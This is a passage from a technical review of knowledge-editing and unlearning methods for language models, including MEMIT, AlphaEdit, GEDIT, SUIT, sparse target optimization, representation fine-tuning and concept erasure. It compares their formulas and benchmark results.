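Meng and colleagues tested MEMIT on 10,000 ZsRE facts in GPT-J. It reached 96.7% efficacy, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. Plain fine-tuning reached 69.6% efficacy. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, reached 21.0%, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. MEMIT changed each layer once, while ROME made 10,000 separate updates without protecting its earlier edits, so ROME's failure doesn't mean that a single rank-one edit is harmful.

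### AlphaEdit: forbidding the directions that other keys use

MEMIT trades new knowledge against old. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by allowing changes only along directions that no other key uses, called the *null space* of K₀. (This is not the down-projection's nullspace from the debate about patching.) If P is the projection onto this space, then PK₀ = 0, so

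(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The values of all the other keys stay exactly the same, whatever Δ is. AlphaEdit can therefore drop C₀ from the formula. Its update is

RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I keeps the update small. Some unlearning methods use similar projections, which a later section covers.

To find P, Fang and colleagues collected keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computed the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. An eigenvalue of zero means that no key has any component along its eigenvector. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as null if its eigenvalue is below 0.01.

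In the two-neuron example, the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, so neither direction is null. A threshold between 1 and 100 would still treat the second direction as null and give roughly the last row of the table, where the value for (0, 1) changes by the full r. The proof that old knowledge stays intact doesn't apply to the key (0, 1).

The main experiment made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. Fang and colleagues report these scores:

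| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| | ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| | MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2% | 18.6% | 83.1% |
| | MEMIT | 98.6% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 96.4% | 75.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 22.2% | 24.3% | 78.5% |
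| | MEMIT | 94.7% | 85.8% | 60.5% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5% | 94.0% | 66.4% |

The AlphaEdit paper also reports that adding the projection to other locate-then-edit methods improved their performance by 36.7% on average. On six language tests, the Llama model edited with AlphaEdit kept its original performance through 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with other methods approached zero after 2,000.

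These scores only compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, so a broken model gets about 50%. ROME and MEMIT had therefore seriously damaged Llama. AlphaEdit did much better, but specificity still fell by 22 points, so it didn't protect many neighbouring facts.

### Why models collapse after many updates

Real keys don't lie exactly along a protected direction. If a key is (1, 0.01), the outright-protection update from the table changes its value by 0.01 r, which is negligible for one edit. But 1,000 similar edits would change the value by 10 times the size of r if they all pushed the same way, or by about 0.3 times the size of r if their directions were random.

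*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured this leakage as the length of ΔK₀ over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. AlphaEdit's leakage grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's. The formulas suggest this is because MEMIT still penalises a rarely used direction more than an almost unused one, while AlphaEdit penalises all directions below its threshold equally. AlphaEdit also estimates the null space from a finite sample of keys, which *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points to as another source of error.

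New edits can also overwrite earlier ones. Adding K_pK_pᵀ to the matrix that the method inverts, as AlphaEdit does, protects earlier edits in the same way as other knowledge. In the BetaEdit experiments, Llama 3 8B had 95.6% efficacy and an MMLU score of 59.8 after 2,000 edits with this protection, compared with 0% and 10.0 without it. Liu and colleagues proved that it also reduces the total weight change, provided that the updates don't oppose each other, which helps explain why general abilities survive. The protection failed when the experimenters took keys from the last token of the prompt instead of from the subject. That token is often a common word such as "is", so many edits have similar keys.

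Much of AlphaEdit's original advantage over MEMIT on Llama may have come from protecting earlier edits instead of from the projection. For the GEDIT paper, Liu and colleagues gave MEMIT the same protection for earlier edits that AlphaEdit has, then made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B one at a time. On the probability comparison that Fang and colleagues used, this version of MEMIT scored 99.0% on efficacy, while AlphaEdit scored 50.1%, as a broken model would. The explanation isn't certain, because Fang and colleagues print MEMIT's formula with the earlier keys included, so the MEMIT they tested may already have had this protection.

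The number of updates seems to matter more than the number of facts edited. In the GEDIT experiments, AlphaEdit collapsed on Llama after 10,000 single edits but not after the same number in batches of 200, which took 50 updates. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, which took only 20 updates per layer.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced the method's original efficacy, generalization and specificity scores at 2,000 edits. At 5,000, efficacy fell to 48–49% in all four models they tested. They suggest that the null space may fill up. The drop itself is doubtful, because efficacy in GPT-J was 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and the BetaEdit paper reports 95.9% for AlphaEdit on the same model after 5,000 single edits, using a stricter test. The loss of general ability in Llama 3 8B is clearer, as its MMLU score fell gradually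 from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over 10,000 edits.

The same study found that AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, where efficacy stayed below 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2's normalisation step after the MLP breaks the assumptions behind the projection. The normalisation could prevent a new value from having its planned effect, but it can't break the protection of old keys, because if an edit leaves the MLP's output for a key unchanged, the normalised output doesn't change either.

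Liu, Liu and Li's BetaEdit puts MEMIT's penalty back inside the permitted subspace. It also recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits to exclude the directions of earlier edits. After 10,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, BetaEdit had 73.2% efficacy, while AlphaEdit and MEMIT were at 0% even with earlier edits protected. Without either of its two additions, BetaEdit also fell to 0% by 5,000 edits. Even the full method lost much of the neighbouring knowledge, as specificity dropped from 21.8% to 10.2%.

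### GEDIT: protecting a core subspace

GEDIT, which a group including all three BetaEdit authors published in November 2026, starts from a statistical model of keys:

k = b + Uz + ε

The vector b is the average key. The ρ columns of the matrix U span a "core" subspace, and z is a vector of ρ independent standard normal variables. The noise ε has a separate variance for each neuron, and these variances form a diagonal matrix D. Under this model, the average of kkᵀ is UUᵀ + D̄, with D̄ = bbᵀ + D, hence the name *low-rank plus diagonal*.

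To fit U and D, Liu and colleagues compute the covariance of 10 million keys from Wikipedia text. The columns of U are the top eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, and D contains each neuron's remaining variance. An energy threshold, such as 85%, sets the rank ρ.

The resulting core is large. In Llama 3 8B, a core that captures 80% of the energy uses 5,958 of the 14,336 dimensions, and one that captures 85% uses roughly half. The best share of energy to capture depends on the model. On GPT-J, efficacy on CounterFact was about 10 points higher with 90% than with 85% or 95%.

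GEDIT penalises changes inside the core with weight β and applies a weight μ to D̄. As β goes to infinity, the update becomes

Δ = RK₁ᵀM(Mᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + μD̄)M)⁻¹Mᵀ

where the columns of M are perpendicular unit directions that span everything outside the core. The final Mᵀ removes the core component of any key, so a key that lies entirely in the core keeps its value exactly. The matrix to invert also has only as many rows as there are directions outside the core. Since the cost of inversion grows with the cube of the size, halving the size cuts it to about an eighth.

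The second part of GEDIT adjusts the strength of protection for each edit. It defines the *editability* of a key as

E(k) = kᵀM(MᵀD̄M)⁻¹Mᵀk / μ

Editability is high if the key has a large component along rarely used directions outside the core. For a single edit, Liu and colleagues prove that

Δk = E/(1 + E) · r

An edit with E = 1 achieves half of the required change, and one with E = 9 achieves 90%. The same formula holds for MEMIT with E = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. In the two-neuron example, this E is 1.01, so MEMIT made only about half of the required change.

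Setting λ to 15,000 is reasonable. Averaged over the keys used to estimate C₀, kᵀC₀⁻¹k equals the number of dimensions divided by λ. For Llama 3 8B, that is 14,336/15,000, or 0.96, so a typical edit makes about half of the required change in each layer. Later layers can make up part of the shortfall.

Liu and colleagues found that when μ was fixed, CounterFact edits with low editability (E) tended to fail, while those with high editability tended to succeed but disturbed neighbouring facts more. GEDIT therefore chooses μ separately for each edit so that E equals a constant, such as 2. It protects other knowledge less during hard edits and more during easy ones, so that every edit achieves the same share of its required change (two thirds when E = 2).

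### Results over 10,000 edits

The GEDIT experiments require the model's top answer to be correct, which is stricter than comparing two probabilities. The table shows results for CounterFact edits made one at a time, with earlier edits protected in every method:

| Model | Method | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | Specificity, 2,000 edits | Efficacy, 5,000 edits | Specificity, 5,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
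| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 0.3% | 21.3% | 0.3% | 21.6% |
| | MEMIT | 97.0% | 18.4% | 87.1% | 14.4% |
| | AlphaEdit | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | GEDIT | 98.4% | 20.6% | 96.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 0.4% | 13.7% | 0.4% | 14.3% |
| | MEMIT | 96.4% | 9.9% | 71.5% | 6.6% |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.0% | 9.9% | 95.7% | 7.1% |
| | GEDIT | 99.4% | 10.8% | 98.1% | 8.2% |

GEDIT had the best scores on both models, except on efficacy in GPT-2 XL, where AlphaEdit was slightly ahead (88.7% against 85.4% after 5,000 edits). After 10,000 edits to Llama, performance had collapsed with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, while the model edited with GEDIT still gave the new answer for 64.7% of paraphrased prompts.

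GEDIT still loses other knowledge. On GPT-J, specificity fell from 14.3% to 6.1% over 10,000 edits. AlphaEdit's fell to 3.6%.

Liu and colleagues don't compare GEDIT with BetaEdit, although the two papers use similar tests and report identical scores for MEMIT on Llama after 5,000 edits. After 10,000 edits, BetaEdit scored 57.4% on paraphrased prompts in Llama and 4.1% on specificity in GPT-J. GEDIT still does better, but by a smaller margin than Liu and colleagues' comparisons suggest.

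### Did earlier methods ignore geometry?

ROME and MEMIT weight every direction by how much other keys use it. In the two-neuron example, this weighting cut the disturbance of the common key from 0.5 r to 0.01 r. Liu and colleagues argue that earlier methods neglect the geometry of stored knowledge and protect all of it uniformly, which is wrong for ROME and MEMIT. If β and μ are equal, GEDIT's objective is the same as MEMIT's, except that it replaces the measured second moments with the approximation UUᵀ + D̄. The criticism fits AlphaEdit better because AlphaEdit treats all permitted directions alike, but it too uses the geometry of the keys to decide which directions to permit.

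The criticism that earlier methods protect other knowledge with the same strength for every edit has some merit. Adapting the strength to each edit raised MEMIT's efficacy on GPT-J after 10,000 edits from 26.7% to 78.1%.

It is less clear that GEDIT works because it protects the core. One result supports this explanation: GEDIT sometimes disturbed old keys more in total than MEMIT did but still had better specificity, which suggests that some directions matter more than others. But another experiment replaced the measured second moments in MEMIT with UUᵀ + D̄ and kept the same finite weight on both parts. This change gives the core little extra protection and mainly discards the correlations between neurons outside it. Efficacy on GPT-J still rose from 26.7% to 71.7%, and specificity from 2.4% to 4.7%. It is not known why discarding those correlations helps.

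AlphaEdit's performance depended heavily on which directions it forbade. When Liu and colleagues kept its formula but replaced the fixed eigenvalue threshold with GEDIT's core, efficacy on Llama after 10,000 edits rose from 0% to 77.8%.

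## What is gained by confining an edit to the fact's own directions?

MEMIT and AlphaEdit take an edit's key and target value as given and look for a weight change that does little harm. Newer methods also restrict the key, the value or both. On Llama 3 8B, one such method preserved more than twice as many neighbouring facts as AlphaEdit. However, these methods often do worse on paraphrases, and the advantage shrinks after thousands of edits. It is less clear that a fact has directions of its own, because quite different directions can produce the same edit.

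### What standard editors leave free

Part of the key for Chrome is specific to Chrome, and part resembles the keys of many other subjects. An update that relies on the shared part also changes those subjects' values.

Suppose a layer has three neurons and the first is active for every subject. The edited subject has the key (3, 1, 0), and another subject has the key (3, 0, 1). Let r be the required change in the edited subject's value. The simplest update, which ignores how often other keys use each direction, is r(0.3, 0.1, 0). It also changes the other subject's value by 0.9r. If we drop the shared first entry and compute the update from (0, 1, 0), the edited subject's value still changes by r and the other subject's value stays the same.

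The drawback appears when rewording the prompt changes the key. If a paraphrase gives the edited subject the key (3, 0.7, 0.3), the first update still makes 97% of the required change, but the second makes only 70%.

The target value is also largely unconstrained. Gradient descent can move the residual stream along any of its 4,096 dimensions. The usual penalties limit the size of the move and its side effects, but don't favour any direction in advance.

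### SUIT: removing what subjects share

SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit), which Park and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, restricts both the key and the value, then applies AlphaEdit's formula. It changes the key in three steps:

1. Collect the keys of 10,000 subjects from ParaRel, a set of facts drawn from Wikidata.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of these keys and keep the fewest directions that hold 40% of the energy, as the columns of a matrix U.
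3. Replace the edit's key k with k′ = k − UUᵀk.

On CounterFact subjects, the removed directions held 28% of the keys' total variance, so they help to tell subjects apart. Park and colleagues treat them as features that are similar across subjects, which is only partly true. Part of what the directions capture may be the average key, which the method doesn't subtract.

For the value, SUIT learns two unit directions, w₁ and w₂, for each edit. If h is the residual stream at the subject's last token, the change is

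δ = (h·w₂ − h·w₁)(w₁ − w₂)

When w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, this swaps the coordinates of h along them. For example, if h = (1, 4) and the directions are the two axes, then δ = (3, −3) and the new activation is (4, 1). Gradient descent finds directions that make the model predict the new object, with a penalty on overlap between them.

Park and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and counted an answer only if the model generated it:

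| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| | SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.3% | 95.0% | 49.0% |
| | SUIT | 98.6% | 93.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 91.6% | 43.4% |
| | SUIT | 99.5% | 86.8% | 74.4% |

Specificity rose on all three models, but generalization fell on two of them. On ZsRE, generalization fell on all three, with the largest drop on Qwen2.5 (from 86.3% to 76.9%).

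The gain is much smaller on a test that only compares the probabilities of the old and new objects, where specificity on Llama rises from 72.7% to 84.4%.

The gain also shrinks with more edits. After 5,000 edits to Llama, specificity was 19.5% with SUIT and 12.8% with AlphaEdit, but SUIT scored lower on generalization (58.2% against 69.4%).

### Which constraint does the work?

Park and colleagues also tested each constraint separately on Llama. The first row is AlphaEdit, which has neither:

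| Constraint | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Value only | 99.7% | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| Key only | 96.4% | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Both | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

The key constraint is what protects neighbouring facts. Used alone, it lowers generalization by 11 points, as the three-neuron example would suggest. Adding the value constraint barely changes specificity and raises generalization by more than the 11 points lost. The reason is unclear, because the value constraint alone lowers generalization.

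A measurement inside the model supports this account of the key constraint. In the first layer that the methods edit, the shared directions accounted for 81% of AlphaEdit's squared change to the values of neighbouring subjects, 68% of MEMIT's and 2% of SUIT's. AlphaEdit's eigenvalue threshold apparently permits many shared directions. That fits the GEDIT experiments, in which forbidding a different set of directions stopped AlphaEdit from failing on Llama.

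SUIT learns a new pair of directions for every edit, so its value constraint is looser than a limit to two fixed directions would be. If w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular, the swap is a reflection, so it preserves the length of h. For any other vector of that length, some perpendicular pair turns h into it. The optimiser can therefore still point the activation in almost any direction, and the constraint mainly restricts its length.

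Park and colleagues compared each learned plane with the unconstrained change for the same edit. About 24% of that change's squared length lay in the plane, versus about 0.05% for a random plane. The part inside the plane raised the new object's probability somewhat more than the larger part outside it, so the plane contains an especially effective part of the change. But the two procedures reached the same answer by moving the activation in largely different directions. Neither result identifies a unique set of directions for the fact.

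### Sparse targets for many edits

SUIT's constraints apply to each edit separately, but edits to the same weight matrix can interfere with each other. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (Chen et al., November 2026) proposes *Sparse Target Optimization* (STO) to reduce this interference.

The update for one edit, a, is the rank-one matrix Δ_a = r_a v_aᵀ. Here r_a is the required change in the value, and v_a = (C₀ + k_a k_aᵀ)⁻¹k_a depends only on the keys. Each entry of Δ_a is an entry of r_a times an entry of v_a. If we multiply the matching entries of two updates and add up the products, the sum factorises:

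⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩ = (r_a·r_b)(v_a·v_b)

This inner product determines how the updates combine, because

‖Δ_a + Δ_b‖² = ‖Δ_a‖² + ‖Δ_b‖² + 2⟨Δ_a, Δ_b⟩

If the inner product of two updates is positive, the updates reinforce each other and the total weight change grows. If it is negative, they partly cancel. The inner product is the product of two factors, so it is zero if either factor is zero. SUIT changes the keys, which affects the second factor, while STO tries to shrink the first.

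Chen and colleagues treat a joint update as approximately the sum of the separate updates. The product form doesn't depend on that approximation, because MEMIT's batch update is exactly a sum of terms r_i v_iᵀ, where v_i = (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹k_i and the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the edits.

Penalising r_a·r_b directly would require optimising thousands of targets together, which takes too much GPU memory. STO instead adds a penalty to each target separately:

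λ₁‖r‖₁ = λ₁(|r₁| + |r₂| + …)

This L1 penalty pushes every nonzero entry towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. Entries that contribute little to the new answer therefore shrink to nearly zero. The squared penalty already in MEMIT pushes less as an entry gets smaller, so it tends to leave many small entries. If each residual uses fewer coordinates, two residuals should have fewer in common.

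Chen and colleagues made 2,000 edits in a single batch. The last column shows how often the model's top prediction on unrelated prompts stayed the same:

| Model and dataset | Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Top prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, CounterFact | MEMIT | 92.3% | 70.4% | 41.9% |
| | STO | 99.9% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ZsRE | MEMIT | 79.5% | 73.5% | 36.0% |
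| | STO | 88.9% | 82.6% | 63.8% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | MEMIT | 99.4% | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| | STO | 99.5% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| GPT-J, ZsRE | MEMIT | 96.6% | 92.5% | 82.1% |
| | STO | 89.1% | 92.8% | 87.6% |

The improvement is large on Qwen2.5 but small on GPT-J, where efficacy on ZsRE fell by more than 7 points. The penalty also works with other editors. Adding it to AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5 raised CounterFact efficacy from 91.6% to 99.7% and the share of unchanged predictions from 38.2% to 71.1%.

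After 10,000 edits to Qwen2.5, MEMIT's efficacy was 5.7% and STO's was 59.0%. Even with STO, only 19.7% of the top predictions on unrelated prompts stayed the same.

A stronger penalty leaves more predictions unchanged but can weaken the edit. On GPT-2 XL, tripling the smallest penalty tested raised the share of unchanged predictions from 63.0% to 67.1%, while generalization fell from 60.0% to 46.3%.

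### Does sparsity explain the improvement?

In Qwen2.5, the L1 penalty lowered the average size of r_a·r_b from 541 to 251. The targets remained almost as good, as their average prediction loss rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161. MEMIT's failures on this model must therefore arise mostly when it writes the targets into the weights, the step where edits can interfere.

The fall in r_a·r_b could come from shorter residuals instead of less overlap. If every residual became 32% shorter and kept its direction, the inner products would fall by the same amount. Chen and colleagues show that the penalty doesn't shrink all entries equally, since the largest kept about 100% of their size while small ones shrank. But removing many small entries also shortens a vector. Cosine similarities, which ignore length, would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report them. It also states that a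 stronger squared penalty hurts performance, but gives no figures.

Sparsity doesn't necessarily reduce the inner products between vectors of a fixed length. Suppose two residuals of length one each use a random tenth of the coordinates, with random signs. On average, both are nonzero in only 1% of the coordinates, but each nonzero entry is about three times as large as a typical entry in a dense vector. These effects cancel, so the mean squared inner product is the same as for dense random vectors. A sparsity penalty can still help by removing components that many residuals share, such as a common average.

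Perpendicular residuals also don't prevent one edit from disturbing another. Edit b changes the value for a's key by r_b(v_b·k_a), which doesn't depend on r_a. If r_a and r_b are perpendicular, edit b can't cancel a's intended change, but it can still shift a's value along r_b. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perpendicular updates don't guarantee that other behaviour is preserved.

Another problem is that an L1 penalty favours changes along the axes of the residual stream, which have no special status in the model's architecture. The vector (1, 0) has an L1 norm of 1. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has the same length but an L1 norm of 1.41. Rotating every residual in the same way doesn't change the result of the interaction formula, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the axes that STO uses.

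Chen and colleagues assume a fixed coordinate system in their probabilistic argument, and they concede that sparse residuals can still concentrate on the same coordinates. They prove a lower bound on the chance that two residuals are perpendicular, but the bound is informative only if the residuals are expected to share fewer than one coordinate. If each residual's coordinates were chosen independently at random from Qwen2.5's 3,584, each residual would have to use fewer than about 60 for the bound to be informative.

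Training may make the axes matter in practice, since common optimisers and normalisation layers scale coordinates separately. Applying the same penalty after a random rotation would test this directly. If the results stayed the same, the model's own axes would not be why STO works.

### Editing activations instead of weights

All of these methods end with a permanent change to a weight matrix. *Representation fine-tuning* leaves the weights alone and trains a small function that changes activations while the model runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, introduced the best-known version, LoReFT:

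Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The rows of R are r perpendicular unit directions. Rh reads the activation's coordinates along them, Wh + b computes new coordinates, and Rᵀ writes the difference back. The activation then has exactly the coordinates Wh + b in the subspace, and everything outside stays the same. (This W is a small learned matrix, not the MLP's down-projection.)

The formula adapts the patch from distributed alignment search, which copies coordinates from another prompt's activation. LoReFT instead learns to compute the coordinates from the current activation. Gradient descent trains R, W and b to make the desired output more likely, and the experimenter chooses the layers and tokens at which to apply the formula.

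The dependence on the input matters more than the formula's exact form. The full formula averaged 42.6% on arithmetic problems with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Omitting Rh gave 42.9%, while replacing Wh + b with a constant gave 37.1%.

A direction that controls an output doesn't have to contain the corresponding knowledge. In one experiment from *ReFT*, changing a single direction at the last token of a prompt made LLaMA recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and this worked at most layers. With random tokens, the model could reproduce sequences of only up to 128 tokens. The intervention probably triggered text the model had already memorised, so the result is poor evidence about where that text is stored.

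### BaFT: deciding when to apply an edit

LoReFT applies the same linear function to every activation it receives, which makes selective edits difficult. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning*, assuming that each activation is surrounded by a ball within which its knowledge stays the same.

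Suppose these balls have radius 1 and an edit moves an activation by a distance of 10. To work on paraphrases, the function must send the whole ball around the old activation into the ball around the new one. Because the function is linear, this requirement limits how quickly its effect can fade with distance. An unrelated activation whose ball touches the old activation's ball is only 2 units from the old activation, so the edit moves it by at least 6, far outside its own ball.

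Their method, BaFT (basis-level representation fine-tuning), adds a weight between 0 and 1 for each direction:

Φ(h) = h + Σ w_i(h) r_i(a_i·h + b_i − r_i·h)

The vectors r_i are the rows of R, and a_i and b_i predict the new coordinate along each one. If every weight is 1, BaFT is the same as LoReFT. Because the weights depend on h, BaFT can apply an edit to some activations and nearly switch it off for others. When examples of unrelated knowledge are available, training lowers the weights on those examples and raises them on the edited facts.

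After 1,000 successive ZsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues measured 50% efficacy and 93% specificity with BaFT, compared with 48% and 64% with LoReFT. BaFT therefore protected unrelated answers much better, but half of its edits failed. MEMIT scored 0% on both measures, though the GEDIT experiments showed that it performs far better when it protects earlier edits.

An ablation with 100 edits to Llama 2 7B suggests that separate directions contribute little of the protection:

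| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 76% | 71% | 84% |
| Separate weights, no unrelated examples | 77% | 71% | 86% |
| One shared weight, with unrelated examples | 67% | 61% | 99% |
| BaFT (separate weights, with unrelated examples) | 73% | 67% | 98% |

Most of the gain in specificity comes from training on unrelated examples, which LoReFT didn't receive. This training reduces efficacy, and separate weights mainly recover some of that loss. For this method, learning when to apply an edit matters more than finding better directions for it.

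### What each method restricts and costs

| Method | What it restricts | What it learns | Extra cost at inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUIT | The key's shared part and the form of the value change | Two directions per edit | None |
| STO | The number of large entries in the value change | One target value per edit | None |
| LoReFT | Changes to r directions at chosen layers and tokens | R, W and b | A small calculation at each chosen token |
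| BaFT | The same, with a variable weight for each direction | R, W, b and the weights | The same, plus computing the weights |

SUIT and STO use their learned values to compute a weight change by formula, so the edited model runs as fast as before. LoReFT adds little computation. With 12 directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream, it needs about 150,000 multiplications per layer and token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion per token. If LoReFT applies only to a fixed number of prompt tokens, the added computation doesn't grow with the prompt's length. BaFT's training also applies the function to every token of the answer. Doing the same during generation makes the total added computation grow with the answer's length.

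Activation edits are also easy to reverse, because they leave the original weights unchanged. This is useful for a correction that may later need updating, but it is a serious weakness for removing dangerous knowledge from an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights can run the model without the edit.

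## Can knowledge be removed by deleting a subspace?

Unlearning removes knowledge without replacing it with a new answer, so the simplest approach is to find the directions in the model's activations that carry the unwanted knowledge and delete them. Deleting a few directions can stop ordinary linear classifiers from detecting a concept, and related methods can reduce a model's score on a chosen task to near zero. These methods work less well when the model should still be able to do a similar task. A later section covers whether the removed knowledge comes back.

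### Erasing a concept from activations

*Concept erasure* starts from labelled activations, such as word vectors labelled as male- or female-biased, and tries to make the label unreadable. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. Delete the direction that the classifier used from every activation.

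The process stops when no new classifier beats guessing. After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that deleting a single direction, the difference between the two groups' means, blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. Deleting that one direction also changed the other words' representations less.

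*LEACE* (2023) explains why one direction is enough. It proves that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean activation. A linear classifier's average output for a group depends only on the group's mean, and with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss. If the means are equal, then, no linear classifier can beat one that gives the same output for every activation. Equalising the means of two groups requires deleting one direction, and for n groups it requires deleting at most n − 1.

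INLP needs more rounds because the best classifier doesn't usually point along the difference in means. Suppose activations have variance 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation, and the group means differ by δ = (1, 1). The first axis is much noisier, so the best classifier relies almost entirely on the second and points along (0.01, 1). Deleting that direction leaves a difference in means of (0.99, −0.01), so INLP needs another round. The number of rounds therefore doesn't measure how many dimensions the concept occupies.

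LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalises the means while changing the activations as little as possible:

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P then projects onto the directions in which the rescaled group means differ, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

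r(x) = x − δ (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀ(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

This has the same form as ROME's weight change, with δ in place of both the key and the required change. In the example, LEACE changes an activation's difference from the mean from (10, 0) to (9.9, −0.1), while orthogonal projection would change it to (5, −5). Both methods equalise the means, but the average squared change is about 2 with LEACE and 50 with orthogonal projection.

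### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose an activation x is −1 or 1 with equal probability in one group and always 0 in the other. Both groups have mean 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but |x| separates them perfectly. Two MLP neurons can compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which sum to |x|, so a single later layer can make an erased concept linearly readable again.

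*LEACE* proposes *concept scrubbing*, which applies its erasure method at every layer in turn. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead trains a nonlinear classifier and uses its gradients to move each activation to where that classifier can't predict the label, though a different nonlinear classifier might still predict it.

Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee covers convex losses, not accuracy. If one group's activations are −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, and the other group's are always 0, both groups have a mean of 0. A threshold at −0.5 still classifies 83% of cases correctly when the groups are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about scores that rank pairs of examples.

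The guarantee also holds only for the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that a classifier might be unable to predict gender when all professions are pooled, yet still predict it among nurses. In some experiments, they therefore trained each INLP classifier on a single profession.

These methods suit concepts that divide activations into labelled groups. It is less clear what labels would separate a model's knowledge of virology from the rest of its knowledge of biology.

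### ProFS: turning a projection into a weight change

Like other activation edits, deleting directions while the model runs is easy to undo. For a single matrix, though, the deletion can become part of the weights. If an MLP's output is Wk and P projects onto the unwanted subspace, then

(I − P)(Wk) = ((I − P)W)k

Replacing W with (I − P)W therefore has exactly the same effect on that MLP's output and adds no computation.

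Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, used this in ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces), which reduces toxic language. It has four steps:

1. Collect activations for pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences, and subtract the non-toxic activation from the toxic one in each pair.
2. Remove the component of each difference along the mean non-toxic activation.
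3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the differences and keep the top directions (2 in GPT-2 medium and 10 in larger models).
4. Delete these directions from the MLP down-projections in the upper layers.

In GPT-2, the first two directions corresponded mostly to swear words, while the next two corresponded to general topics such as politics. Deleting too many directions would therefore remove harmless content.

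Without the second step, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose from 29.7 in the original model to 94.9, compared with 32.5 for the full method. The model's output also became largely nonsensical, because the mean direction carries information about very common words.

Uppaal and colleagues compared ProFS with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which fine-tunes a model to prefer one text in each pair. They used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO, and scored the toxicity of continuations to provocative prompts:

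| Model | Original | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| OPT 6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% |

ProFS reduced toxicity more than DPO did on four of the five models, and Mistral 7B's average score on seven general tests fell by less than one point. But more than half of the measured toxicity remained in every model. One likely reason is that ProFS changes only some of the MLPs, so attention and earlier layers can still write the deleted directions into the residual stream.

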